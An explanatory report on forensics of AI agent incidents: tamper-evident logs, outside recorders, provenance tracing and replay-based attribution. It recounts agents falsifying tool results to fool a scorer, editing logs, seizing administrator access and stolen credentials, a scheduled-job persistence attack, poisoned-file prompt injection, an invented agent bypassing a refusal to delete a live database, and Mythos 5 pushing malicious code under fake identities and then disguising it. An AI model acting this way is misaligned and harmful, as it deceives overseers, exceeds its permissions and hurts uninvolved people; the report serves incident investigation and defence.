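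A harness can also omit events from its records unintentionally. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records looked complete but lacked tool calls that the model had made.

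Careful readers often miss alterations to logs. When researchers made small, plausible changes to records, the AI reader with the fewest false alarms detected 49% of them, and panels of three people detected 37%.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that stronger signatures can't reveal actions that an agent leaves out of its log. For example, in one possible history, an agent sends two emails, both with a person's approval. In another, it also sends a third without approval and doesn't log it. The signed logs are identical, so nobody can tell from them alone which history took place.

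An outside record can separate the two, though it may raise new questions. In an example Zhao constructed for teaching, an agent's signed log lists three external emails and passes every check, while the company's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The investigator needs another record to determine which happened, such as one that identifies the program that sent the fourth email.

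Zhao also shows that a claim of good conduct is much easier to disprove than to prove. If the list of approvals is complete, one email without approval disproves the claim that "a person approves every email". To support that claim, the company needs a record that would have captured every email the agent sent.

### False tool results in the Hugging Face transcripts

In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of false tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or just over 7%. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then wait, but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST", and it came back immediately.

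The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the AI classifier that found the 96 cases missed others, including one by the agent that founded the message board. All the cases the investigators saw were obvious tests. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, but could not rule it out.

At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. They seem to have wanted to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to read the transcripts. This was the aim, rather than fooling a person, wherever the investigators saw a motive in an agent's reasoning. According to the investigators' short summary, agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. One of the most serious examples of such deception was a malicious code change with a misleading description.

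The agents showed little interest in altering their chain of thought, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it, and some wrote there that a test had worked. This probably made the falsification easier to find. An agent that wanted to deceive a human investigator would have more reason to hide its reasoning too.

A tool call and its result in a transcript therefore do not prove that the command ran or returned that result. The preparations for the falsification were visible in the transcripts, so an investigator can look for the point after which an agent's tool results become doubtful.

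Some agents also edited or deleted logs inside their own environments. This did not affect the evidence, because the investigators read transcripts that came from a different source. They found no case in which an agent had changed those transcripts afterwards.

A gap in a transcript does not by itself show tampering. Most of the transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' environments sometimes reset and erased recent steps. Some agents tried to cause such resets, but the investigators saw no sign that they had succeeded by 13 July.

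The message board served as a second record, but the agents could write to it. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages, but saw none succeed. OpenAI reported that by 19 July, agents had administrator permissions on the cluster that ran Artifactory. OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. The investigators think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board before then, but they can't rule it out.

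The names on the board did not prove who had written a message either, because any agent could use any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had posted public keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages. The signatures can show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not which agent held it.

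### Records the agent cannot reach

The remedy is to record the run from several places and compare the records. In the shop's case, five records could contain evidence about the deletion at step 6.

| Where the record comes from | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The harness | The command and the result "success" | Whether the result is genuine |
| The model provider | The text the model received and returned | Whether the command ran |
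| The kernel of the test server | Which process ran the command and what address it contacted | Why the agent ran it |
| A network proxy | When the connection opened, and to where | The content, if encrypted |
| The live server | The deletion, the account and the sender's address | Who was using the token |

The kernel, the core of the operating system, is a good place to record activity because an ordinary program can't open a file or a network connection without it. *AgentSight* (2025) observes an agent's system calls and encrypted traffic using eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. An agent with administrator rights might be able to switch off such a recorder, so log entries should be sent to another machine immediately.

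Dai and colleagues tested how much a second record helps. A process outside the harness logged every exchange with the model, every program that started and every file that changed. The researchers compared this log with the harness's own record. Anything found only in the outside log had been omitted from the harness's record, and anything found only in the harness's record had been fabricated or changed.

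The comparison exposed all 28 of the false records that the hash chain had passed. In a harder test, the researchers fixed the rules before the runs and used a model from a different company. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for fabrications raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The researchers also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to write 100 fabrications that would get past them. The original check missed 35, all of which reused a genuine sentence from the record, and a one-line change fixed this.

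What an outside recorder can detect depends on where it sits. In 11 runs, the researchers changed a failing test result to a passing one before it reached either the model or the harness's record, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result as the record. The log of programs showed the failure in all 11 runs because it had captured the failure code each test program returned. The Hugging Face agents' false tool results were similar, since the model received the same output that appeared in the transcript. A copy of the model's traffic would have matched the transcript, and only a record of what ran could have contradicted it.

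These tests used coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, so the method might work less well on runs that last for days. The outside log took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

Investigators should also consider who the record needs to be independent of. If they doubt only the agent, a harness log that the agent can't alter may be enough. If they doubt the harness, they need something like the second recorder. If two companies disagree and one of them runs both recorders, the other has little reason to accept either record. The model provider's copies of the model calls can help in that case. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the outside log exactly.

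### Signed receipts and their cost

The service that receives an agent's request can also provide evidence of it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service signs a receipt for each request, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public Merkle log. Neither the agent nor the company that runs it can forge a receipt without the service's key. The receipt contains digests of the request and the response, so the owner still needs the originals to read the contents.

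In most of the seven comparable schemes that Figuera surveys, the agent's operator holds the signing key. That is enough to detect later edits, but not to settle a dispute involving the operator.

Sello also has gaps. An action that involves no participating service leaves no receipt, a service could collude with the operator, and a public log could withhold some of its receipts. Figuera also acknowledges that no service has adopted the protocol and that services have little reason to. In the shop's case, the live server could sign receipts itself, but its signing key would have to be stored where the administrator's token gives no access.

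The cryptography is cheap, as these measurements show.

| Proposal | Who writes the record | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | A recorder that intercepts tool calls | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event |
| Figuera | The receiving service | About 0.45 milliseconds and 467 bytes per receipt, and 0.28 milliseconds to check one |
| Bodea and colleagues | A privileged layer of a protected virtual machine | Performance similar to an unprotected system |

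At the rates Bindschaedler and colleagues report, recording the Claude run with 1,881 actions would have taken about a tenth of a second of extra computing and just under a megabyte of storage. Their recorder leaves out the model's reasoning because of privacy, intellectual property and some providers' contracts, so anyone investigating an agent's intentions would have to get that reasoning elsewhere. They also state that completeness is not a goal, so some actions may never reach the recorder.

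Draft standards have so far concentrated on changes made to records after they are written. Zhao cites a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force that requires audit records to be tamper-evident. The draft's minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient. Zhao recommends that organisations also name a second system, such as a mail gateway or an authorisation server, to record each kind of consequential action, and that they routinely compare its records with the agent's. For the shop, the second record would be the live server's log of administrative commands. A daily comparison would have revealed that the "unused test copy" was a live database.

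## How are effects traced back to the actions that caused them?

Once investigators have records they can trust, they usually use a provenance graph to trace the damage back to the action that caused it. *Minos* (2026), which describes a system for searching these graphs, defines the nodes as things like processes and files, and the edges as the causal dependencies between them. If one process writes a file and a second process then reads it, one edge runs from the first process to the file and another from the file to the second process. The kernel can record these events as they happen.

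### Searching backwards from the damage

Investigators of computer break-ins have searched these graphs backwards since the early 2000s. They start with the damaged object and the time of the damage, then read the log from the latest event to the earliest. They add an event only if it could have affected an object already in the graph and happened before that object's cut-off time. The cut-off for the damaged object is the time of the damage, and the cut-off for each object added later is the time of the event that brought it in.

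In the invented shop's case, the records of the two servers might contain these events, with the clocks already corrected:

| Time | Event | Does the search add it? |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:40 | The harness reads a list of products | No, this is too late to affect the deletion |
| 14:02:12 | A database client deletes "orders_copy" | Starting point |
| 14:02:10 | The harness starts the database client | Yes |
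| 14:01:55 | A backup program reads the old script | No, reading the script does not change it |
| 14:01:40 | The harness reads the old script | Yes |
| Months earlier | An administrator saves the old script | Yes |

The search finds a path from the administrator's script through the harness to the deletion. But an edge shows only that one thing could have affected another. If the nightly clean-up job had also connected to the database before 14:02:12, the search would have added it too, and the investigator would have had to decide whether the job or the script caused the deletion.

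The client ran on the test server and the database on the live server, so the investigator has to match the two ends of the connection by address, port and time. In *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*, King, Mao and colleagues extended backward searches to several machines.

An agent's graph includes more than files and processes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on agents' records, adds nodes for instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls and memory. It also points out that a log gives the order of events, but analyzing the dependencies between them requires a graph.

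### Dependency explosion

Backward searches work badly on long-running programs. At step 5 the shop's agent searched the disk for another way in, so by 14:02:10 the harness had received text from perhaps thousands of files. Any of them could have influenced the delete command, so the search includes them all as possible causes. Researchers call this dependency explosion.

In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, Lee, Zhang and Xu measured how many possible causes a backward search can return in a realistic attack scenario. A user kept an email program and a web browser open for 29 minutes, received 14 emails and visited 11 websites. One email contained a link to a malicious program, which the browser downloaded. A backward search from that program led to the browser, but the browser had received data over more than 200 connections, and the whole graph had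 354 edges. Choosing the connection closest in time to the download would have given the wrong answer, because that connection went to Google.

The researchers split each long-running process into units. Such programs typically run in a loop that handles one request, email or page at a time, and all 94 programs they examined had this structure. They logged where each pass through the loop began and ended, and which passes handed work to others. The search could then follow only the passes connected with the malicious email, which cut the graph to 23 edges. The extra logging slowed programs by less than 1.4%.

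Cruder methods can remove the cause an investigator is looking for. An earlier one, which split processes at each read from the network, left 145 edges in the same case but lost the path to the email that started the attack.

An agent also runs in a loop, but splitting the loop into passes helps much less with tracing causes. An email program can usually handle each message independently, whereas an agent's model receives most of the earlier text again at every step. Each output could therefore depend on every message, file and tool result in the context window. Compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary, doesn't solve this because the summary could depend on all the text it replaced.

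*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a cautious way to track these influences. The system labels each piece of input with its source, then gives the model's response the labels of every message and tool description in the input. This is safe, but the labels may include many sources that didn't influence the response. For example, the shop's delete command would carry the labels of the owner's request, the list of databases, the subagent's answer and every file that the disk search returned.

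A less cautious approach, which the paper credits to other researchers, is to identify the messages that influenced a response and regenerate the response from those alone. This suits a live system, which can act on the new response. In an inquiry, the agent has already acted on the original response, so a similar new one suggests but does not prove that the omitted messages did not matter.

Investigators can often narrow the search by comparing the content of an action with what the agent had read earlier. The administrator's token is a long random string, so if it appears in only one earlier tool result, the agent almost certainly got it there. The decision to delete the database is harder to trace, because the command doesn't include any of the subagent's assurance that nobody was using the database.

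*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between ways an outside source can influence an agent's action. Its auditing program, NeuroTaint, first looks for content from the source in the action, even if paraphrased. If it finds none, it removes or changes the source and checks whether the agent would still have acted the same way. It also tracks text that an agent saves in one session and uses in another.

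In 400 test scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its score combining these two measures was 0.928, against 0.522 for an existing method. The researchers built the benchmark around the three kinds of influence that NeuroTaint looks for, so NeuroTaint may well be less accurate in a real inquiry. Its counterfactual check also relies on a language model, which can wrongly predict what another model would have done.

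Investigators also need to be clear about what they are tracing. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) criticises methods that look for one "primary" cause of an action, and proposes starting from a specific question instead. In the shop's case, asking "Where did the server's address come from?" leads to the old script, while asking "Why did the agent think nobody needed the database?" leads to the subagent's search. Both answers are correct, and the owners would need both to prevent a repeat.

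### A scheduled job that outlives the agent

Some tracing tools follow process ancestry. If the agent's process starts a shell and the shell starts a program, the tool records what all three do. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the harmful process does not descend from the agent's process.

1. An attacker gets an agent to write a script and add it to the machine's list of scheduled jobs.
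2. The agent exits.
3. An hour later cron, the Linux service that runs scheduled jobs, reads the list and starts a shell, which runs the script.
4. The script opens a connection to the attacker's machine.

The shell is a child of cron, which shares no ancestor with the agent except the processes that start the system. Timing helps little because an hour of other activity separates the agent's work from the connection. AgentSight, the kernel-level recorder, relies on process ancestry, timing and matching text, so Bao and colleagues conclude that it would miss the link.

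A conventional provenance graph does better, because it can trace the script from cron's shell back to the process that wrote it. But the graph represents the agent's entire session as a single node, so the investigator would learn that the agent wrote the script but not which request led to it.

AgentLoupe attaches labels to files. It reads the agent's exchanges with the model before encryption and after decryption, and gives each new, independent prompt a number. If the prompt that led to the scheduled job gets number 41, the agent's process carries 41, as does any process it starts. When one of them writes the script, AgentLoupe stores 41 with the file's inode, an identifier that stays the same if someone renames the file. When cron's shell opens the script an hour later, it picks up 41 and passes it to the connection. The investigator can then search for 41 to find the prompt, the script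 and the connection.

Labels that spread this way could also cause a dependency explosion. For example, if a session loads a labelled file of instructions, everything it does afterwards could inherit the old label. AgentLoupe therefore assigns a new number at the next independent prompt and records a link to the old one. The investigator can follow the link, but the two histories stay separate.

To measure the cost, Bao and colleagues ran Claude Code on three tasks, five times each.

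| Task | Extra time with AgentLoupe | Extra time with AgentSight |
|---|---|---|
| Studying a code repository | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing a program | 8.0% | 2.5% |
| Compiling a program | 7.7% | 1.7% |

AgentLoupe was tested on two staged attacks and traced the effect to its origin in both. One attack used a scheduled job. In the other, one session planted a harmful instruction in a file, and a later session loaded the file and followed the instruction.

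Two successes do not establish an accuracy rate, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not measured how often labels spread too far or miss a real link. They also leave a comparison with other tools in the same environment to future work, so they probably inferred AgentSight's failure from its design rather than testing it. In the scheduled-job case, one label covered five model calls and 165 log entries, so an investigator would still have had to find the call that produced the script.

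AgentLoupe stores its labels in the kernel of one machine. In the shop's case, the labels would reach the connection from the test server but not the database at the other end. To trace the effect into the database, the investigator would need an identifier that travels with the request, or a match by time and address.

### Finding the entry point in an application's code

Sometimes an agent causes damage because it read malicious text, and the people repairing the application need to know how that text got in. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes Origin, a tool for finding the entry point, which the paper defines as the function call that first brought the malicious text into the application.

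One case involves GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that searches the web and a user's documents and writes reports. A user complained that one report contained false information. The log listed the task, the research plan, the web pages and the requests to the model. From these, the analyst ruled out manipulated web pages and fabrication by the model, which left a poisoned file in the user's document collection as the remaining explanation. But the log did not include individual function calls, so the analyst couldn't tell which call had loaded the file.

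The program's code contained 1,895 calls that might have brought in outside content. The analyst matched messages in the log with the lines of code that print them and discarded the calls that could not have led to those lines, which left 1,518. Checking these by hand would have taken hours, because a name like "load" could mean opening a web page in one function and reading a local document in another.

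Origin sorts functions by what they do with information. Some receive messages from the user, some plan and act, some retrieve stored documents or memories, and some assemble prompts. Developers first label the functions that deal directly with a source of information (41 of 607 in GPT-Researcher). Origin then applies fixed rules to extend the labels along the paths that data can take through the code.

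The analyst needed two queries. The first searched for functions on the paths that lead from stored documents into a prompt and from a prompt to an action, and it returned 135. From these the analyst picked out, mostly by name, the call that wrote the finished PDF and the call that loaded local documents. The second query searched for the paths between those two calls and returned four. One of them matched the attack, and the entry point was the call that had loaded the poisoned file.

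Knowing the exact call lets the user find the poisoned file among hundreds and delete it, if the application logs the inputs to that call. If it doesn't, the developers know where to add logging.

Harmful content can also enter in one session and do damage in another. In one case, an attacker sent a message that Quivr, a chat assistant, saved in its chat history and retrieved in a later chat. The analyst traced the later chat back to the stored history, then the history back to the attacker's message. The two paths could be connected because both used the same database table.

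Cai, Kim and Liu report that an analyst using Origin found the correct entry point in all eight incidents they studied, across five applications. Five incidents took two queries and three took four. The first query in each search reduced the part of the data-flow graph left to inspect by 64% to 94%. The researchers also gave three existing code analysis tools the correct entry point and the final effect, but the tools confirmed the connection in only one of 24 attempts.

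The paper describes the researchers' experience with Origin, so analysts who know the tool less well might need more attempts. A more serious limit is that Origin is for applications whose code determines the order of the main steps. In agents like OpenClaw, the model chooses the next tool during the run, so investigators can't tell from the source code which tool brought in the harmful text. Origin succeeded with SWE-agent, where the model also chooses tools in a loop, because the entry point and the final effect were outside that loop. The shop's agent made its harmful choices inside the loop, so an investigator would need the transcript and the system logs.

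### Which agent acted, and on whose authority?

Following a graph back from an effect may lead to an account that many agents share. According to OpenAI's technical report, many of its research runs used the same Artifactory credential. On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw to gain administrator access with that credential, and another agent then used that access to create a permanent user. Artifactory's records of account names could not show which agent had done what.

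The problem also affected other companies' logs. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. After that, any agent that had read the post could have sent a request under one of those users' names.

Shared credentials also make it hard to tell whether one agent influenced another. On 11 July, agents in separate runs repeated a technique that one agent had used to read files from Hugging Face's servers. They could have learned it from the board, but agents sometimes found the same method independently. On 9 July, for example, two agents had separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their test environments. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the second agent read the first one's message before it acted. A record of who wrote each message doesn't show this, and neither does a record of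 reads if all the agents used the same account. Wijk and colleagues could trace messages to their readers because they had the transcripts.

Giving each run its own short-lived credential helps investigators tell runs apart, but only if the service requires credentials. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July, but its timeline of the incident shows that on 8 July an agent created the new message board with requests that required no credential. Separate credentials also stop being reliable when agents steal or exchange them. Investigators should therefore compare the account name with evidence that is harder to share, such as a network record of which machine sent the request.

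An account name also does not show who granted the authority. If the shop's owner had given the agent the administrator's token, the live server's entry would have looked the same as it did when the agent found the token by itself. The owner could instead issue a token for this run only, which names the owner as granting the authority and the agent as using it. A deletion with that token would point to the owner's permission, while a deletion with the administrator's own token would show that the agent, or someone else, had gone outside that permission.

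As in the case of the cancelled packaging order, the "user" in a subagent's transcript may be the parent agent. The graph therefore needs an edge from the parent's tool call to the subagent's first message, and the search has to continue into the parent's context. The parent may have copied its instruction to the subagent from a web page, in which case neither the human user nor the parent wrote it.

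Agents can also influence each other through ordinary files. Cai, Kim and Liu studied an attack on MetaGPT, a program in which several agents develop software together. One agent wrote a specification to disk, an attacker altered the file, and a second agent wrote code from it. The agents were coordinating as the designers intended. If the harness had recorded a digest of the file when the first agent saved it and again when the second agent opened it, the change would have been easy to find.

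Most of these connections would be explicit if each message or file carried the identifier of the model call that produced it, and the harness recorded which identifiers each agent received. The harness has to attach the identifiers because agents can write anything in the text, as they did with names on the message board. A complete chain of identifiers would show that one agent received another's message, but investigators would need replays to find out whether the message changed what the agent chose to do.

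### Filling gaps without inventing links

Part of the chain may be missing because a log has expired or someone has deleted it. Zhao and colleagues describe how HunterAgent, the system that stops when it runs short of evidence, handles a gap between two recorded events.

1. The language model proposes what could have happened in between, such as a process that opened a network connection. It can describe the event but cannot supply the identifiers that would prove it took place.
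2. Fixed rules look for those identifiers in the surviving records. For a connection, the addresses, ports and protocol must all match, and the times must be close. For a process, the program, user, start time and chain of parent processes must agree.
3. If the rules find no match, the system can keep the link as an unconfirmed lead, at a cost. The cost is higher if the event does not resemble a known attack technique or if the delay is unusual. The system rejects any link in which the effect comes before the cause.

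Confirmed links add no penalty to a chain. The system continues a chain with L unconfirmed links only while its total penalty is at most B × (1 + 0.25L). To set B, the researchers removed single links from records of harmless activity, had the system rebuild them, and chose a value that covered 99% of the resulting penalties. For one set of Windows records, B was 3.9. If each unconfirmed link adds a penalty of 2, a chain with three of them has a total of 6, which is under its limit of about 6.8. A fourth raises the total to 8 but the limit only to 7.8, so the system abandons the chain.

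The final graph keeps confirmed links and unconfirmed leads in separate layers, so a reader can see which parts rest on records. On the same Windows data, the researchers removed increasing shares of the log entries:

| Log entries missing | Reported links that were correct | True links found | Investigations that ran out of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1% | 88.4% | 2.9% |
| 30% | 90.4% | 81.5% | 15.3% |
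| 50% | 87.2% | 59.8% | 70.1% |
| 70% | 84.0% | 27.3% | 95.7% |

As evidence disappeared, the system found far fewer links, but most of those it reported were still correct. Forged evidence is harder to handle because a forged record can seem to confirm a link that never existed. With 30% of entries missing, adding false network records equal to 5% of the day's total reduced the share of reported links that were correct from 90.4% to 81.7%.

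Investigators could use the same division of labour for an agent's run, and treat a script that the agent may have deleted as a lead until a kernel record shows that the script's process started. HunterAgent would need changes first, because it takes its suggestions from a library of known attack techniques. The shop's agent was only trying to free up disk space, which does not look like an attack, so the system might score the true explanation poorly.

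## Which decision in a long run made the difference?

A complete provenance graph of the shop's run would link the lost database to the delete command, the administrator's token and the subagent's answer. To find which step mattered most, investigators have to estimate what would probably have happened if each step had gone differently. They do this by resampling, which means rerunning the model many times from a chosen point and counting how often the run ends in harm.

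### Measuring one step

Let p_t be the chance of harm given everything in the run up to and including step t. The contribution of step t is the change from the step before:

Δ_t = p_t − p_(t−1)

If 20 of 100 continuations from just before a step end in harm, and 70 of 100 from just after it do, the step raised the risk by about 50 percentage points. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 12 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 38 to 62 points. With only ten continuations from each position, the same proportions give an interval from 12 to 88 points. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 570 continuations from each position.

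Here are made-up values for the shop's run:

| Step | Chance of losing the live database afterwards | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4% | |
| 1. The agent lists the databases | 5% | +1 |
| 2. The agent accepts the subagent's one-line answer | 15% | +10 |
| 3. Compaction drops the warning about customers | 25% | +10 |
| 4. The server refuses the delete command | 20% | −5 |
| 5. The agent looks for another way in and finds the token | 70% | +50 |
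| 6. The agent runs the command with the token | 100% | +30 |

The first error is at step 2, where the agent doesn't ask where the subagent looked. This raises the risk only a little, because the agent has several later chances to correct it. The risk rises most at step 5. The last chance to stop comes just before step 6, when the agent could still check which server the script's settings point to. If an inquiry reports only one of these as "the" mistake, the owners will probably fix only one thing. Step 3 isn't a decision by the agent, but it raises the risk as much as the first error does.

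Δ_t can understate the importance of a step when the agent's choice there was predictable. Continuations from before step 5 include whatever the agent chooses at step 5. If it nearly always looks for another credential after a refusal, the risk is already high before step 5 and barely rises afterwards. Investigators should therefore also replace the action with a specific alternative, as *ReplayRCA* does. If 70 of 100 continuations end in harm after the agent looks for a credential, but only 2 of 100 do after investigators have it stop and ask the owner, the choice mattered a great deal even though Δ_t is small.

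Measuring the risk at every step of the Claude run with 1,881 actions would take about 188,000 continuations, at 100 per step. An investigator can instead measure the risk at the midpoint, move to the half where it rose more, and repeat. This takes about eleven measurements, but it can miss a place where the risk rose and then fell again.

When investigators measure many steps, some will seem important by chance. Suppose the true risk stayed at 50% for 1,000 steps, and investigators ran 100 continuations from each. The largest apparent jump between neighbouring steps would still be more than 20 percentage points. Any step that stands out needs a second measurement with new continuations.

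### Asking a model to name the step

It would take much less work to have an AI model read the transcript and name the step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* with Who&When, a benchmark they built from the failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the earliest one at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, while the best for finding the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

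Newer models are probably better at this, but the scores are hard to interpret. The annotators were unsure about some of their labels and settled disagreements by discussion. The definition also favours early errors. In the shop's run it would probably pick step 2, so a model that answered "step 5" would get no credit for finding the largest jump. In an inquiry, a model's answer is most useful for suggesting where to start replaying.

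### The AISI incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used replays to study an incident in its own tests. It ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, where each agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope in nine of its 43 runs.

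AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets a system through software that the system gets from elsewhere. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of it.

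1. The task instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route. The agent tried permitted methods and failed.
2. It found a test machine that contacted GitHub, a site where developers share code. It concluded that it should plant malware in a GitHub project for the machine to download. The project it chose belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the test.
3. It opened an account, getting around the sign-up checks, and proposed a malicious change to the project's code. It also emailed the project's maintainers, the people who approve such changes, and posed as a human user.
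4. An outside developer ran other code from the agent in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers. The agent used another fake identity to vouch for the change.
5. The maintainers did not accept the change. The agent was still pressing them when it used up its token budget and the run ended.

AISI adds that when someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. The agent had a clear chance to stop late in the run and did not take it. Its first error came much earlier, at step 2, when it did not properly check whether the project had any connection with the test network.

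The faulty instructions are an obvious possible cause of the agents' unsanctioned actions, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also took such actions in some runs where the instructions were sufficient to solve the task as intended. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in seven of ten Mythos 5 runs with faulty instructions, the agent tried to attack the route the instructions prohibited. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions.

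### Replaying the attack

In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues published AISI's replays of this run in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The replays started where the agent was about to submit the malicious code. The researchers compacted the transcript up to that point into a summary, edited the summary, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access produced the tool results.

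The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to the summary. With all 16, it stated that the maintainers were real people outside the authorised targets, that an attack would have real consequences, and that it would not lead to the flag. The researchers ran 25 continuations with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to 16. They counted the attack as continuing if the agent took, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.

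Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 cases. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. The 95% intervals (about 86% to 100% and 3% to 31%) don't overlap, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

The risk of an attack was already close to 100% by the time the agent was about to submit the code, so the decision that made the difference must have come earlier. A direct prohibition changed the agent's behaviour, but a full description of the situation did not. However, the edited summary still listed the attack among the next steps. More replays with that plan removed would show whether the model was pursuing its goal or mostly following the plan it had written.

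The researchers also asked the models about the situation without having them resume the task. Once the summary contained about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, but it often attacked in situations where it gave that answer. So did OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 never attacked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

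In another experiment, they questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of its attack. The longer the attack went on, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. The tool results did not justify this answer. Opus 5 reviewed them for the 25 runs and judged that they counted against a connection between the maintainer and the test in 18 runs and for one in only one run. Mythos 5's arguments were often poor. For example, it treated the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human developers keep such files. An agent's explanation late in a run may therefore have formed after the decision it is supposed to explain.

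### Early and late warnings

Anthropic, which had studied four other incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), replayed the same AISI run from several points. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Start of the replay | Original text | Text edited to mention real people |
|---|---|---|
| Early, before the attack | Began the attack in 83% of replays | Began it in 13% |
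| Middle or late in the attack | Stopped unprompted in 2% | Stopped in 5% |

A reminder about real people made a 70-point difference before the attack and a three-point difference once it was under way. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up "momentum". This fits AISI's finding, since its replays also began after the agent had started to act against the maintainer. Together, the two sets of replays indicate that the most important decision came at the start of the attack, well before the malicious code change that made the incident serious.

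The early and late replays are not quite comparable. In the early ones, Anthropic edited the model's own reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. In the later ones, it edited the transcript to show that the agent was dealing with real developers. A model may well give more weight to its own apparent thoughts than to a fact in its records. The 13% figure also covers only what Mythos 5 does if it considers the harm, not what would lead it to do so.

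The 83% means the model was already very likely to begin the attack before it did, so most of the risk came from combining this model with this task. Newer Claude models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays. Replacing the model therefore reduced the risk at least as much as editing its reasoning did.

### One run or a general tendency?

Replays of one transcript can't show how often a model would do something similar in other situations, so Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 other simulated security challenges. In each, the agent started with a summary of failed attempts to solve the task. The researchers counted how often it tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party.

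| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason in its reasoning for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
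| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The attack in the incident was therefore not a fluke for Mythos 5. The last column is useful for predicting the next incident. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult, so it might go ahead if the attack looked easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs before reaching the turn limit.

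### Where replays can mislead

A simulator can produce plausible server output, but it can't establish what a particular maintainer would have done on a particular day. AISI's replays are therefore good evidence of what the agent would try next, but hardly any evidence of whether it would have succeeded. Anthropic's replays have the same weakness, since a Claude model simulated the tool results. Errors also build up over a long continuation, because the agent responds to invented results and the simulator then responds to the agent. Because the results are simulated, replays also provide little evidence about effects outside the model, which investigators have to trace through system records.

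Some models notice when their tool results are simulated. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 9% of the AISI continuations. GPT-6 Astra considered it much more often, and in 89% of runs on the 100 other challenges, it stated that its tool results were fabricated. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because a model that treats its environment as simulated may attack more readily than it otherwise would.

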